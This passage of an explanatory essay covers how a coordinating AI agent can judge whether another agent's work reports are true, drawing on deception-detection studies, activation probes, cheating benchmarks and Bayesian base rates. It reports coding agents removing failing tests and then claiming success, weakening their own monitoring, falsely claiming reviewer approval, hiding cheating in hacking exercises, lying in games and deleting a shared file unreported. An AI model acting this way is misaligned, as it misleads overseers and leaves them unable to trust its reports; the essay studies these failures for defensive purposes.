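Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tried to improve language models' judgment by telling them what to look for. They tested seven theories of deception with four models and 700 written statements, including hotel reviews, opinions about friends, court testimony and denials of cheating. Each prompt gave the core principles of one theory. In half the runs, a search system also supplied six relevant passages from publications on that theory. Of the 39,200 judgments, 54.6% were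 right.

| Theory | What it tells the judge | Accuracy | Judged true | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Details and complications | True accounts contain more detail and more complications | 58.8% | 46.9% | 0.50 | −0.13 |
| Verifiability approach | Honest people give details that others could check | 55.2% | 32.2% | 0.51 | −0.53 |
| Leakage | Liars' feelings show in their faces and behaviour | 53.2% | 55.7% | 0.11 | 0.13 |
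| Four-factor theory | Arousal, emotion, mental effort and self-control produce signs of lying | 53.2% | 58.3% | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Truth-default theory | Most people are honest, and listeners believe by default | 57.9% | 88.1% | 0.07 | 1.17 |
| Information manipulation theory | Deceivers distort or, most often, leave out information | 52.7% | 68.2% | −0.04 | 0.48 |
| Interpersonal deception theory | Deception develops through the exchange between speakers | 50.9% | 58.9% | −0.04 | 0.23 |

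About 59% of the statements were true, so answering "true" every time would have been more accurate than using any of the theories. Truth-default theory has the second-highest accuracy in the table, despite a d′ of only 0.07, because it made the models judge nearly every statement true and most of them were.

Markowitz and Levine conclude that a theory gives a model a rule for judging a message without evidence, but little help in finding evidence. The results for five of the theories fit that conclusion. The two theories about detail did better, with a d′ of about 0.5, but much of their advantage came from the hotel reviews, where models given only the verifiability principles recognised 79% of the true reviews and 65% of the fake ones, a d′ of 1.2. On opinions about friends, the principles of details and complications produced a d′ of only 0.1. A person lying about a friend can borrow details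 from real life instead of making them up, as someone inventing a hotel stay must.

The retrieved passages made almost no difference. Accuracy was 54.5% with them and 54.6% without, and the share judged true fell from 59.7% to 57.0%. Every run included the principles of some theory, so the experiment can't show whether a model given no theory would have done better or worse.

### Training on examples

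Training a classifier on labelled truths and lies seems to work better than giving a model instructions. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 74.4% across 3,653 text classifiers where half the statements were lies. Large language models did no better than simple statistical methods. Methods that rely on people coding statements by hand also reach about 70%, so the text itself may contain only limited evidence of lying.

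An accuracy of 74.4% on both truths and lies gives a likelihood ratio of 2.9. If the coordinating agent could judge reports that accurately, judging a report truthful would raise its belief that the tests pass from 70% to 87%, compared with 73% if it relied on a human judge's impression.

A classifier for coding agents' reports would probably do worse than this. Classifiers were about five percentage points less accurate when researchers tested them on a different dataset from the one used for training, and fewer than a quarter had been tested this way. The labels are often doubtful. Only 12% of the studies used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify, and some inferred who was lying from court decisions or other people's impressions. Where 90% of statements belonged to one category, the classifiers' average accuracy was 83.6%, below the 90% they would have scored by always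 choosing that category.

### Models under pressure from users

Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, studied how models respond when a user disputes their answer, which is closer to most of what agents do than judging a stranger's hotel review. They picked questions that each model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then pressed for a different answer, which was right only when the model had been wrong. The user gave no reasoning, and only disagreed, claimed expertise, cited a textbook or repeated the demand.

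Giving in to a correct challenge counts as a hit, and giving in to a wrong one counts as a false alarm. A negative c therefore means the model gives in readily. Two versions of GPT-6 Luna had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8 and gave in to a wrong user at most 25% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2 and three small Ministral models had a d′ below 0.9. Llama 3.3 70B gave in 96% to 100% of the time, whether the user was right or wrong.

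GPT-6 Luna may do so well because a model can work through an exam question again and check whether the proposed answer is correct. The coordinating agent cannot check "all tests pass" this way, because the sentence contains nothing to work through. The correct and incorrect challenges also involved different questions, and a model may change its answer more readily when it was less sure of the original, which could be a simpler explanation for the high d′.

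Five of the seven models gave in more readily when a challenge cited a textbook they couldn't consult than when it simply disagreed. The citation also made four of them worse at telling correct challenges from wrong ones. More forceful wording had little further effect. A coding agent's report might have a similar effect if it mentions a test log that the coordinating agent can't open.

Basta and colleagues also told three of the models to change an answer only if re-examination or checkable evidence supported the change. When users claimed authority, the instruction cut the rate at which Llama gave in to wrong users from 97% to 11%, but it also cut Llama's acceptance of correct challenges from 99% to 38%. GPT-6 Luna gave in less often to both correct and wrong users, with no improvement in d′, and the smallest Ministral model hardly changed. Only Llama got better at distinguishing correct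 challenges from wrong ones, and part of that gain probably reflects how close to 100% its earlier rates were.

As in the hotel-review and theory experiments, instructions greatly change a model's tendency to judge messages true or false, but have a smaller and less predictable effect on its ability to tell true messages from false ones.

Evidence from outside the conversation may help more. In a second experiment, the models worked as customer-support agents that were allowed to change an account's email address only if a system message confirmed the user's identity. Five of the seven, including Llama, never made the change without confirmation, and they acted on at least 98% of confirmed requests. The task and rules also differed from those in the first experiment, so the system message may not fully explain the better results.

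### Reading a model's internal activations

Some researchers look for lies inside the model that produces the message. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to separate honest from dishonest statements using these numbers. Most probes calculate a weighted sum:

score = w · h + b

The list h holds the activations at one layer, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. If a model represents the truth internally while it writes a falsehood, a probe could catch a lie that nobody could detect from the text.

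von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested eight earlier probes on role-play. Three models answered nearly 1,500 factual questions, once as a helpful assistant and once as a character who would deny the facts, such as a flat-earther. The researchers counted the characters' false answers as lies because they contradict what the model says by default, and because a reader is misinformed either way.

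Each probe's score is its AUROC, the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen true answer above a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is chance, and people would score about 0.56. On answers from Llama 3.3 70B, most of the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.94. But every false answer came after instructions to play a character, and every true one came after ordinary instructions, so a probe could score well just by recognising the instructions.

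When both kinds of answer followed the same character instructions, one probe's score fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another's from 0.86 to 0.44, so both ranked false answers above true ones more often than not. A probe trained on a much larger set of paired honest and dishonest replies stayed at 0.90.

A further test explains some of these failures. The model received a sum, such as 7 + 6, and an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", broke the instruction by using parentheses, while the wrong answer, "[11]", followed it. All but one of the earlier probes scored below chance. They had apparently learned to treat following instructions as a sign of honesty, probably because the two occurred together in their training examples. The remaining probe scored 0.96 on this test but zero on one involving a character's private false beliefs.

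von Klinski and colleagues built a new probe whose training examples include true answers that break instructions. It scored 0.98 with both kinds of answer under the same character instructions, and 1.00 on the bracket test. The perfect score is unsurprising, since they designed the training to remove that weakness. Other weaknesses probably remain. On the model Gemma 4, one older probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for misleading cues, yet scored 0.17 when true and false answers followed the same character instructions.

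Suitable lies for testing probes are also hard to find. Smith and Chughtai (2025) argue that a deception detector needs unambiguous examples of models being honest and deceptive, including examples of strategic deception, the kind that poses the most serious risks. A model that denies the moon landing because it was instructed to play that role is a poor substitute for one that deceives strategically.

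Most recipients could not use a probe, because it needs the activations of the model that wrote the report, and commercial services usually return only text. The coordinating agent's own activations are no replacement, because its model had no access to the test run. A company that runs both agents on its own computers could calculate the probe's score and attach it to each report, but even a probe that detected every lie would miss honest mistakes.

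### How far the results apply to agents' reports

People wrote or spoke most of the messages in these experiments, and many of the lies were entirely made up. Loconte and colleagues found that 64% of studies dealt with fabrication and 42% used fake reviews. A coding agent that overclaims has usually done part of the work, so its report mixes a false claim with many true details. Language models can also invent specific details as easily as they write anything else. So although the amount of detail helps to expose fake hotel reviews, it may be a poor guide to whether an agent's report is true.

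The hotel reviews have also been public since 2011, so the models may have seen them and their labels in training. Barkett and colleagues think the effect on the scores is negligible but did not measure it. If it is larger, the scores on these reviews are too high.

Models also change faster than researchers can test them. By 2025, Barkett and colleagues could no longer get the GPT-3.5 model used in the earlier experiment, so they tested its successor, GPT-3.5 Turbo. Under the neutral prompt it judged 53% of the reviews true, while the earlier models had judged 99% of messages true. The comparison is loose because the earlier figure averages three models and includes other kinds of message, but one model's tendency to judge messages true is clearly a poor guide to the next model's. A designer who wants to know how well the coordinating agent tells true reports from false ones could test it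 on a few hundred old reports that someone has already checked, and repeat the test whenever the model changes.

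## Setting the starting level of belief

Reading a message closely adds little, so what the coordinating agent should believe depends mostly on what it knew before the message arrived. Statisticians call the starting level of belief the prior. For an agent's report, the obvious source of a prior is the base rate, the share of reports of the same kind that turn out to be false.

A weak detector's verdict barely changes the probability that a report is a lie. At the average rates that Bond and DePaulo found, people judge 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. A verdict of "lie" is therefore only 1.2 times as probable for a lie as for a truth (0.47 / 0.39). If 2% of reports are lies, that verdict raises the probability that a particular report is a lie to 2.4%, and if 10% are lies, to 11.8%. The last column of the table is for a text classifier instead of a human judge. The classifier is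 right 74.4% of the time about both truths and lies, which is the average accuracy that Loconte and colleagues reported.

| Share of reports that are lies | After a person's "truth" verdict | After a person's "lie" verdict | After a classifier's "lie" verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.6% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 11.8% | 24% |
| 37% | 34% | 41% | 63% |

The odds of a lie are more than five times higher in the second row than in the first. A recipient learns more from finding out which row applies than it could from a human judge's verdict, or even the classifier's.

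When 90% of reports are true, human judges are right only about 60% of the time because they judge each report on impression alone. A recipient that applied Bayes' rule to the same impressions would never put the chance of a lie above 12%, so it would believe every report and be right 90% of the time.

A recipient has to know whether its starting figure already accounts for the report. In the opening example, the coordinating agent began with a 70% chance that the tests pass and applied the coding agent's likelihood ratio of 4.9 to reach 92%. It could instead have begun with the base rate for "pass" reports, of which 60 in 746, or 8%, were false and 92% were true. That 92% already accounts for the report, so multiplying the odds by 4.9 would count the report twice and raise the figure to 98%.

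### Base rates for AI agents

The most direct evidence comes from false claims of completion in ordinary work. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined about 8,600 real coding sessions for "overselling", which includes declaring unfinished tasks done, overstating certainty and hiding errors. A language model scored each session against a written rubric and flagged severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions from a public collection and 0.1% of sessions from Transluce, the research organisation where Zhang works. In one public session, an agent removed a failing test and then said it had converted the tests.

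Zhang counted overselling as severe only if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, but the 37% that Yang and colleagues found includes every work report with at least one false or unsupported claim, however minor. Zhang used the same rubric for both collections, so the gap between 1.8% and 0.1% probably reflects differences in the users, their tasks, and the models they chose.

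The coordinating agent should care about falsehoods serious enough to make its next step a mistake. A wrong file count in the summary doesn't affect whether it should delete the old database, but a missing table does, even if the coding agent's claim was too mild to count as severe. The rate of these consequential falsehoods is probably between 1.8% and 37%.

Rates also differ between models. Zhang warns against using the coding sessions to compare them, because each model handled a different and non-random set of jobs. A benchmark avoids this problem by giving every model the same jobs. The security company Gray Swan launched one, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI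 and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rate was 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The test can separate the best models from the worst, but its estimates are too rough to separate models with similar scores. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Cheating on a task differs from making a false report. An agent may tamper with the program that scores its work and then openly describe doing so, while an agent that never cheats may misread its test output and report the wrong result. Faisal describes a Gray Swan scenario in which an agent had to free up space in shared storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

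Still, when agents cheat, they often don't admit it. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers models that attempted to cheat in hacking exercises. When researchers asked whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models did not consistently admit the attempt, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Some models may have misunderstood the rules.

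A designer who wants to use a cheating rate has to convert it:

share of reports that are false = cheating rate × share of cheating that the agent conceals + (1 − cheating rate) × share of other reports that are false

Suppose an agent falsely reports honest work in half the runs where it cheats, and 2% of its reports from other runs are false. Nobody has measured these two figures, so the results only show how the formula behaves. The share of false reports would be 2.4% at a cheating rate of 0.8%, 5.8% at 8.0%, and 32% at 62.8%. For the model that cheats least, at 0.8%, more than four fifths of the false reports would come from runs where it didn't cheat, so reducing its cheating further would hardly improve its reports.

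The measured rate can vary greatly with the type of task and the thoroughness of the audit. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models at hacking exercises. Under the ordinary instructions, 37.1% of the successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Earlier audits had found cheating in 0.3% of all logs and 3.4% of successful attempts. Some of that gap may come from differences in the models and the attempts, but a low published rate can also mean that the audit was not thorough. AISI treats its own detected rates as lower bounds for this reason.

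Harder tasks seem to produce less reliable answers. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (Wu, Du et al., 2025) tested 16 models with lists of who could contact whom and questions about whether one person could reach another through a chain of contacts. If a link was missing, a second question covered a shorter part of the chain with the same gap. Some models wrongly answered that the long chain was complete, then correctly answered that the short one was broken. Stronger models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro began to contradict themselves this way when the long chain had 20 people, while the smaller phi-4 did so at five.

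Wu and colleagues interpret these contradictions as deception, partly because each model leaned consistently towards one kind of wrong answer. But a model that loses track of long chains and tends to guess "yes" would produce the same pattern, so the scores don't establish how often the models lie. They still support starting with more doubt when the task is harder. For example, a coordinating agent should be less ready to believe a report that a 200-table migration is complete than the same report about a 12-table migration.

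The right starting level may also depend on the kind of claim. Agents seem to be less reliable when they say they have finished a job than when they admit they have failed. Zhang found that agents had seriously weakened the monitoring or review of their work, without permission, in 1.9% of the public sessions, and some of these agents falsely claimed a reviewing agent's approval. A coordinating agent could therefore keep separate starting levels for "the tests pass", "the job is complete" and "the user approved this".

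For the migration, it might begin with the range from 1.8% to 37%. The 1.8% looks too low because a migration is a long job in which one missed table matters. Many of the faults behind the 37% would not affect the deletion, so that figure looks too high. A starting figure of about 15% is reasonable, and close to the 17% chance in the opening example that at least one of the message's two halves was false.

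### Incentives as evidence

A recipient often knows what a reporter stands to gain before any message arrives, so incentives belong in the prior. In *Overlooking the Obvious*, Bond, Howard and colleagues (2013) made 32 students watch a clock, a boring task, and then describe a school course that they had liked or disliked. Half of the students could avoid another 15 minutes of clock-watching only by lying about their opinion, and the other half only by telling the truth. All 32 students chose the option that let them avoid it.

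Judges who saw only a recording of the incentive were right 97% of the time about whether the student went on to lie. Judges who saw and heard only the student's description were right 58% of the time. When judges saw the incentive and then a silent video of the student, their accuracy fell to 76%. Judgments from the silent video alone were about as accurate as guessing (51%), yet adding it led people to discount nearly perfect evidence. A coordinating agent therefore has good reason to record its prior before reading a report closely. It can then see how far a confident tone has moved its estimate and ask whether the tone deserves that much weight.

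Knowing an agent's incentives rarely settles whether its report is true. The coding agent has a reason to report a pass whether or not the tests pass, which suggests that more of its reports are false but doesn't show which ones. Suppose the coordinating agent learns that the coding agent's developer rewarded reported passes in training without checking them. The coordinating agent might then raise its estimate of the false-pass rate from 20% to 60%, and a "pass" report would raise its belief from 70% to 79% instead of 92%.

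Language models respond to incentives, at least in games. In *Do Large Language Models Exhibit Spontaneous Rational Deception?*, Taylor and Bergen (2025) had eight models secretly choose one of two options and then send the other player a message. Nobody told the models to deceive. In a competitive game where the other player had yet to choose, a lie could help, and the models misstated their choice in 217 of 1,152 games (19%). The rate ranged from zero for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 49% for Llama 3 70B. When the other player had already chosen, so that a lie could achieve nothing, the models misstated their choice in only 50 games (4%).

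The odds of a lie were therefore about five times higher when the model could gain from lying. If the same ratio held for reports that are otherwise false 2% of the time, an incentive to lie would raise the probability of a false report to about 9%, while a human judge's "lie" verdict would raise it only to 2.4%. But the ratio comes from older models playing an abstract game, and it could be quite different for current coding agents.

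Measured base rates already include the effects of ordinary job pressures. The coding agents in Zhang's sessions had the usual reasons to appear successful, so a recipient that starts from the 1.8% base rate should not raise it for those reasons. It should adjust the rate only for something unusual, such as a threat from the coordinating agent to replace the coding agent unless the tests pass.

A designer who controls the reporter's instructions can lower the base rate of dishonesty. Reminding models that lying is morally wrong cut the rate of lies in Taylor and Bergen's competitive game from 19% to 9%, although Llama 3 70B still lied 40% of the time. In Kouremetis's audit, stricter instructions reduced overall cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but made four of the models cheat more.

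It's less clear whether language models make sensible allowances for other people's motives without help. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) treats vigilance as what connects a listener's beliefs about a speaker's trustworthiness and incentives to how far the listener should change its mind. It suggests that models lack vigilance when they obey ill-intentioned users or agree with whatever a user believes. But a model could recognise a bad motive and comply anyway, so these failures do not prove that it missed the motive. *Under the Influence* (2026) reviews research showing that people track how accurate their informants are, a related skill that appears early in childhood. A designer who doubts that the coordinating agent can do the same could write the reporter's incentives and a starting level of belief into the agent's instructions.

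### Whether agents should believe by default

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether trust in what others say needs evidence. David Hume argued in 1748 that people are justified in believing witnesses only because experience shows that testimony usually matches the facts. Thomas Reid argued in 1764 that trust comes before such experience, because nature gave people a tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they are told. He pointed out that children are the most trusting even though they have the least experience. A common objection to Hume is that nobody has personally checked enough testimony to justify how much everyone relies on it. This objection is weaker for agents, because a company can compare thousands of stored reports with the logs. Reid's argument is also weaker for agents, because nothing guarantees that the two tendencies match. One developer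 may train a coordinating agent to accept other agents' claims, while another trains a coding agent in a way that encourages it to overclaim.

In *When to believe lies*, Levine argues for believing statements by default because assessing every one would be overwhelming. For this default to serve people well, lies should be rare and often discovered later, and liars should face consequences when they are caught. Any of these conditions may fail to hold for AI agents.

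False reports are rare for some agents and common for others. A recipient also has to count honest errors, which surveys of lying leave out. Among people, a small minority tells many of the lies. Agents within one company are less varied, because the company may run thousands of them on one model, all with much the same habits. If that model tends to overclaim, hardly any of the company's agents may report reliably, even if most models on the market are accurate. An average across models would then be a poor estimate of how reliable that company's agents are.

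An agent may misreport its actions even to agents that work for the same company and share its goal. Taylor and Bergen also tested a cooperative game in which both players did best by choosing the same option. The models misstated their choice in 15% of these games, not much less than the 19% in the competitive game. In 164 of the 172 misstatements, the model announced the cooperative option but took the safer one. Similarly, a coding agent might take a less risky shortcut but report that it used the thorough approach its colleagues wanted.

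False reports should be easier to discover among agents than among people, because software can log every command. But someone still has to examine the logs, and the agent's own account may not help. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, and that questioning them didn't reliably expose it either. If the coding agent missed a table, the company may not notice until a customer asks for a lost record, long after the agent's session has ended.

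Agents differ most from people in what they lose when a lie is discovered. A person may lose a job or a friend. An agent often has no memory of its earlier sessions, and the company can assign the next job to a fresh copy that has no record of the lie. The developer may lose customers or correct the fault in a later model, but that takes time and doesn't affect the agent that made the report.

Taylor and Bergen's results are mixed on whether future consequences discourage lying. When the competitive game had three rounds instead of one, the models could expect the other player to react to a lie, but lying in the first round fell only from 19% to 16%. Claude Opus lied in 24 of 144 first rounds but only once in the third round. Fear of retaliation can't explain that drop, because the third round was the last.

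The human default therefore does not apply to AI agents in general. It is reasonable for a particular model and kind of claim if someone has measured a low rate of false reports and a mistake would be easy to undo. Otherwise, the coordinating agent should start from an explicit estimate of how often such reports are false.

### When to act on a report

The coordinating agent also needs a rule for deciding when its belief is strong enough to act on. Let p be the probability that the report is true, G the gain from relying on it if it is true, and L the loss from relying on it if it is false, both compared with not relying on it. Relying on the report is worthwhile on average when

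p × G − (1 − p) × L > 0

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + G)

In the opening example, this threshold was 67% for the user guide and 99% for the deletion, which would save one hour if the report was true and lose a hundred if it was false. The highest acceptable chance that the report is false is therefore G / (L + G), which is 33% for the guide and 1% for the deletion.

These limits determine how precise the prior has to be. A 15% chance that the report is false is well below the limit for the guide, and so is most of the range from 1.8% to 37%. For the deletion, even 1.8% is too high. The coordinating agent can therefore make both decisions without an exact figure. It needs a better estimate when a step's limit is close to its starting figure. If connecting the website to the new database now would save two hours and reversing the change would take ten, the limit is 2 / 12, or 17%. The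 agent should then go ahead if it thinks the chance of a false report is 15%, and wait if it thinks the chance is 20%.

The agent can also use the rule to work out how much more evidence it needs before acting. For the deletion, the odds that the report is true must exceed L / G, which is 100 to 1. If the report has a 15% chance of being false, the odds are only 5.7 to 1, so the agent needs evidence that is at least 18 times as probable if the report is true as if it is false (a likelihood ratio of 18). An impression of honesty as informative as a human judge's has a likelihood ratio of 1.15 and a "truth" verdict from the text classifier has one of 2.9, so even together they would fall far short.

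Waiting can also do harm, and G has to include the harm that acting now would prevent. If attackers were exploiting a flaw in the old database and deleting it at once would prevent 50 hours of damage, the threshold for deleting it would fall from 99% to 67%. L has to include the losses of everyone who relies on the report. If ten other agents will start work on the new database as soon as the coordinating agent accepts that the migration is finished, a false report wastes their time too, so the coordinating agent should require a higher probability before telling them to begin.

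## Checking a report for consistency

The coordinating agent still needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of at least 18 before it deletes the old database, and the report's content might supply it. The coordinating agent can compare parts of the report with each other, and compare the report with what the coding agent wrote earlier, with other agents' reports, and with facts it can inspect. In *The devil is in the detail*, Hudson, Vrij and colleagues describe the same four comparisons in police work, where the report is a suspect's statement and the facts are the evidence.

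| Compare the report with | A fault this can expose | A false report that passes |
|---|---|---|
| Itself | It lists 212 tests run, 209 passed, and none failed or skipped | An invented result whose numbers add up |
| The reporter's earlier statements | The coding agent planned to move twelve tables and now mentions nine | The same false claim, repeated |
| Other agents' reports | A monitoring agent found the test system offline during the supposed run | A mistake that both agents share, or a story they agreed on |
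| Facts the recipient can inspect | The new database has no table of invoices | A fault in something the recipient didn't inspect |

The table ranks the checks from weakest to strongest by how much belief should rise when a report passes. Failing any of them can be strong evidence against the report. Suppose that 99% of true reports and 90% of false ones contain no internal contradiction. A report without contradictions then has a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which raises the coordinating agent's belief from 85% to 86%. A contradiction is ten times as probable in a false report as in a true one, so finding one lowers belief from 85% to 36%.

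### Comparing a report with itself

Some contradictions, unlike a mismatch between 209 and 212, appear only after a calculation. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether language models notice such contradictions when they combine several sources. Six models read workplace chats in which a senior colleague, an outside institution, a third party and an analyst estimated the same quantity. Each model then gave its own estimate. Depending on the scenario, the quantity was the share of customers that a company keeps, the return on an advertising campaign or the prevalence of a disease.

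To see what made the models trust the analyst, the researchers varied how the analyst presented the estimate. The analyst could give a bare number or describe a sensible method, and could back the method with valid statistics, impossible ones or none. In the customer scenario, the analyst had data on 2,400 accounts and estimated that the company keeps 75% of its customers. The valid version gave a 95% confidence interval from 72% to 78%, while the impossible version gave one from 74.97% to 75.03%. A simple random sample of 2,400 produces an interval about 3.5 percentage points wide, nearly 60 times as wide as the impossible one, which would require data on millions of accounts.

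Pradhan and Goley measured the analyst's influence with a source preference index:

index = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (analyst's estimate − average of the other sources)

An index of 0 means the model followed the other sources, and 1 means it adopted the analyst's figure. In one run, the other sources averaged about 82% and the analyst claimed 49%, with an impossibly narrow interval. Claude Sonnet 4.5 called the interval suspicious in its reasoning but still estimated 52% to 55%. The midpoint, 53.5%, gives an index of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82), or 0.86.

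When the analyst disagreed with all the other sources, describing a sensible method raised the index, and adding valid statistics raised it further. Replacing the valid statistics with impossible ones still produced about 74% of that further rise. It should have produced none, because a figure that cannot be right is no reason to trust an estimate. Statistical jargon that didn't suit the task, however, left the index close to its level for a number given alone.

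When the researchers asked for a statistical review of the analyst's claim alone, every model identified the interval as impossible in at least 95% of reviews. In the chats, the five models whose reasoning was visible questioned the interval in only 12% to 29% of runs, and they still endorsed the analyst in 48% to 77% of the runs where they questioned it.

This comparison has two weaknesses. The models had instructions to look for statistical faults when they reviewed the claim alone, but not when they saw it in the chat with other sources, so those sources may not explain the whole difference. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed alone, so criticism by itself did not show that a claim was faulty.

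Some flaws were also too hard for the models in either setting. In the advertising scenario, the analyst reported a p-value (the probability of getting a result at least this strong by chance) of 0.00003 from an experiment in 14 regions. There are only 3,432 ways to divide 14 regions into two groups of seven, so the type of test the analyst used cannot give a p-value below 1/3,432, or about 0.0003. No model identified this flaw in more than 23% of its separate reviews.

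Pradhan and Goley also trained probes on the activations of two open models, Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1. When the models were given a claim alone, probes trained on one scenario could distinguish valid from impossible statistics in another, with average scores of 0.87 and 0.88, where 0.5 is chance. In the chats, the scores fell to 0.52 and 0.56. The models' activations may therefore not have represented the flaw when several sources appeared together, although the probes could have missed a more complex signal.

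The researchers then tried to fix the problem with instructions. Asking the models to evaluate all sources critically made little difference. A checklist that named the exact flaws to look for, such as intervals that are too narrow, had much larger effects. The table gives the index without and with the checklist when the analyst was the only dissenter.

| Model | Impossible statistics | Valid statistics | Gap between the two |
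|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 → 0.28 | 0.68 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.22 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 → 0.19 | 0.72 → 0.42 | 0.08 → 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 → 0.26 | 0.58 → 0.54 | 0.10 → 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 → 0.38 | 0.40 → 0.52 | 0.01 → 0.14 |
| OLMo 3.1 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.81 | 0.06 → 0.11 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 → 0.36 | 0.24 → 0.48 | 0.00 → 0.12 |

The checklist made three models rely less on the analyst even when the statistics were valid, but it made OLMo and Qwen rely more on the analyst even when the statistics were impossible. Pradhan and Goley conclude that instructions produce blanket scepticism, because every model that became less trusting of impossible statistics also became less trusting of valid ones.

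That conclusion seems too strong, because the checklist did help the models tell valid statistics from impossible ones. The gap between their reliance on the two widened in all six models. GPT-5.4's reliance on impossible statistics fell by 0.22, while its reliance on valid ones fell by only 0.04. But the checklist targeted a specific flaw, and a recipient rarely knows in advance which flaw to look for. A more realistic instruction, to verify that each source's statistics were internally consistent, worked well only for Opus 4.5. The other five models lowered their reliance on valid and impossible statistics by similar amounts.

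For the migration, an ordinary program could do some of this checking. It could confirm that the numbers of passed, failed and skipped tests add up to the number run, and that the reported duration is long enough for that many tests. The coordinating agent would then get the result without having to spot a mismatch itself while reading several reports at once.

### Comparing it with the reporter's earlier statements

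Experiments mostly contradict the common belief that a changing story is a sign of lying. Hudson and colleagues cite a 2003 study in which 82% of police officers shared this belief, expecting truthful statements to be more consistent over time than deceptive ones.

In 1999, the psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall proposed the "repeat versus reconstruct" hypothesis to explain why liars and truthful people can be about equally consistent. Liars want to appear consistent, so they try to remember what they said last time and repeat it. Truthful people reconstruct the event from memory, which adds and drops details each time.

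Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson questioned 10 honest pairs and 10 lying pairs twice about an alibi. Individual liars were as consistent over time as individual truth-tellers, and the truth-tellers added more new details. In Hudson and colleagues' experiment, 160 people chose either to steal a USB stick and lie about it or to watch a nature documentary and describe it truthfully. The liars' accounts were slightly more consistent, because the truth-tellers remembered extra details the second time. Using a new interviewer or asking for the story in reverse order did little to make the liars less consistent.

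Consistency becomes more informative when liars can't prepare. *Learning to Detect Deception from Evasive Answers and Inconsistencies across Repeated Interviews* (Masip, Martínez and colleagues, 2018) used interviews with 24 people who had committed a mock crime and 24 who had spent the time on four innocent tasks. The guilty had to claim they had done those tasks. Interviewers asked everyone 16 questions, including some about minor details such as how many chairs were in a room, and pressed for quick answers. A week later they asked the same questions again without warning.

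Masip and colleagues gave the transcripts to 475 students and 142 police officers. Each group of judges used a different kind of evidence to decide who was lying.

| Evidence the judges used | Students' accuracy | Police officers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency between the two interviews | 64.5% | 59.7% |
| Consistency on the central questions only | 73.7% | 71.5% |
| Whatever they chose | 75.9% | 76.9% |
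| Evasive answers, such as "I don't remember" | 87.0% | 85.5% |
| Consistency and evasive answers together | 87.8% | 93.2% |
| The correct answers to the questions | 98.8% | 98.9% |

Judges who used only consistency did worse than judges without instructions, many of whom also noticed when suspects didn't know the answers. A statistical program that used only consistency recognised 71% of the truthful suspects and 67% of the liars, so its "truth" verdict has a likelihood ratio of 2.2. Students who could compare each answer with the facts, which made the suspects' consistency unimportant, reached an accuracy of 98.8%. That accuracy on both truths and lies would give a ratio of about 80.

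Repetition is probably even less informative when the reporter is an AI agent. The agent can copy a claim word for word from an earlier message that is still in its context, whether the claim is true or false. If the software has shortened or removed the earlier messages, an honest agent may contradict itself because it no longer has the details.

Some earlier statements are still useful for checking the final report. Before the migration began, the coding agent had no failure to hide, so the coordinating agent can compare the report with the original plan to move twelve tables. If the report mentions only nine, the coordinating agent should ask about the other three. The coding agent may have had a good reason to leave them out, such as finding that they were empty.

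### Comparing it with other agents' reports

Agreement between reporters is weak evidence if they could have prepared their answers together. In the alibi experiment, the lying pairs agreed with each other more than the honest pairs did. People judging statements still tend to rely on such agreement. Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson asked 120 students to judge statements from repeated interrogations, and the reason the students gave most often for their verdicts was how consistent the two suspects in a pair were with each other. None of the signs they used did much to distinguish lies from truth, and students who had more statements to compare were no more accurate. Agents that share a message board can coordinate their reports just as the lying pairs could.

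A contradiction is more informative, because at least one of the two reports must be wrong. Anthropic tested whether its models use contradictions to work out whom to trust. In each episode, a listening agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which of two routes to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world, such as the speed of a route. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that mattered to the decisions. Nobody warned the listener that a scout might be unreliable.

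Anthropic compared the models with two simple policies. One trusted every scout and averaged their reports. The other stopped using the liar's reports once they contradicted those of two other scouts.

Two contradictions can be enough to identify a liar if exactly one scout lies and the others are never wrong. Suppose scout A reports that the coast road is clear, but scout B reports that it is blocked. The liar must be A or B. If A then reports that the bridge is open, but scout C reports that it is closed, the liar must be A or C. Since there is only one liar, it must be A.

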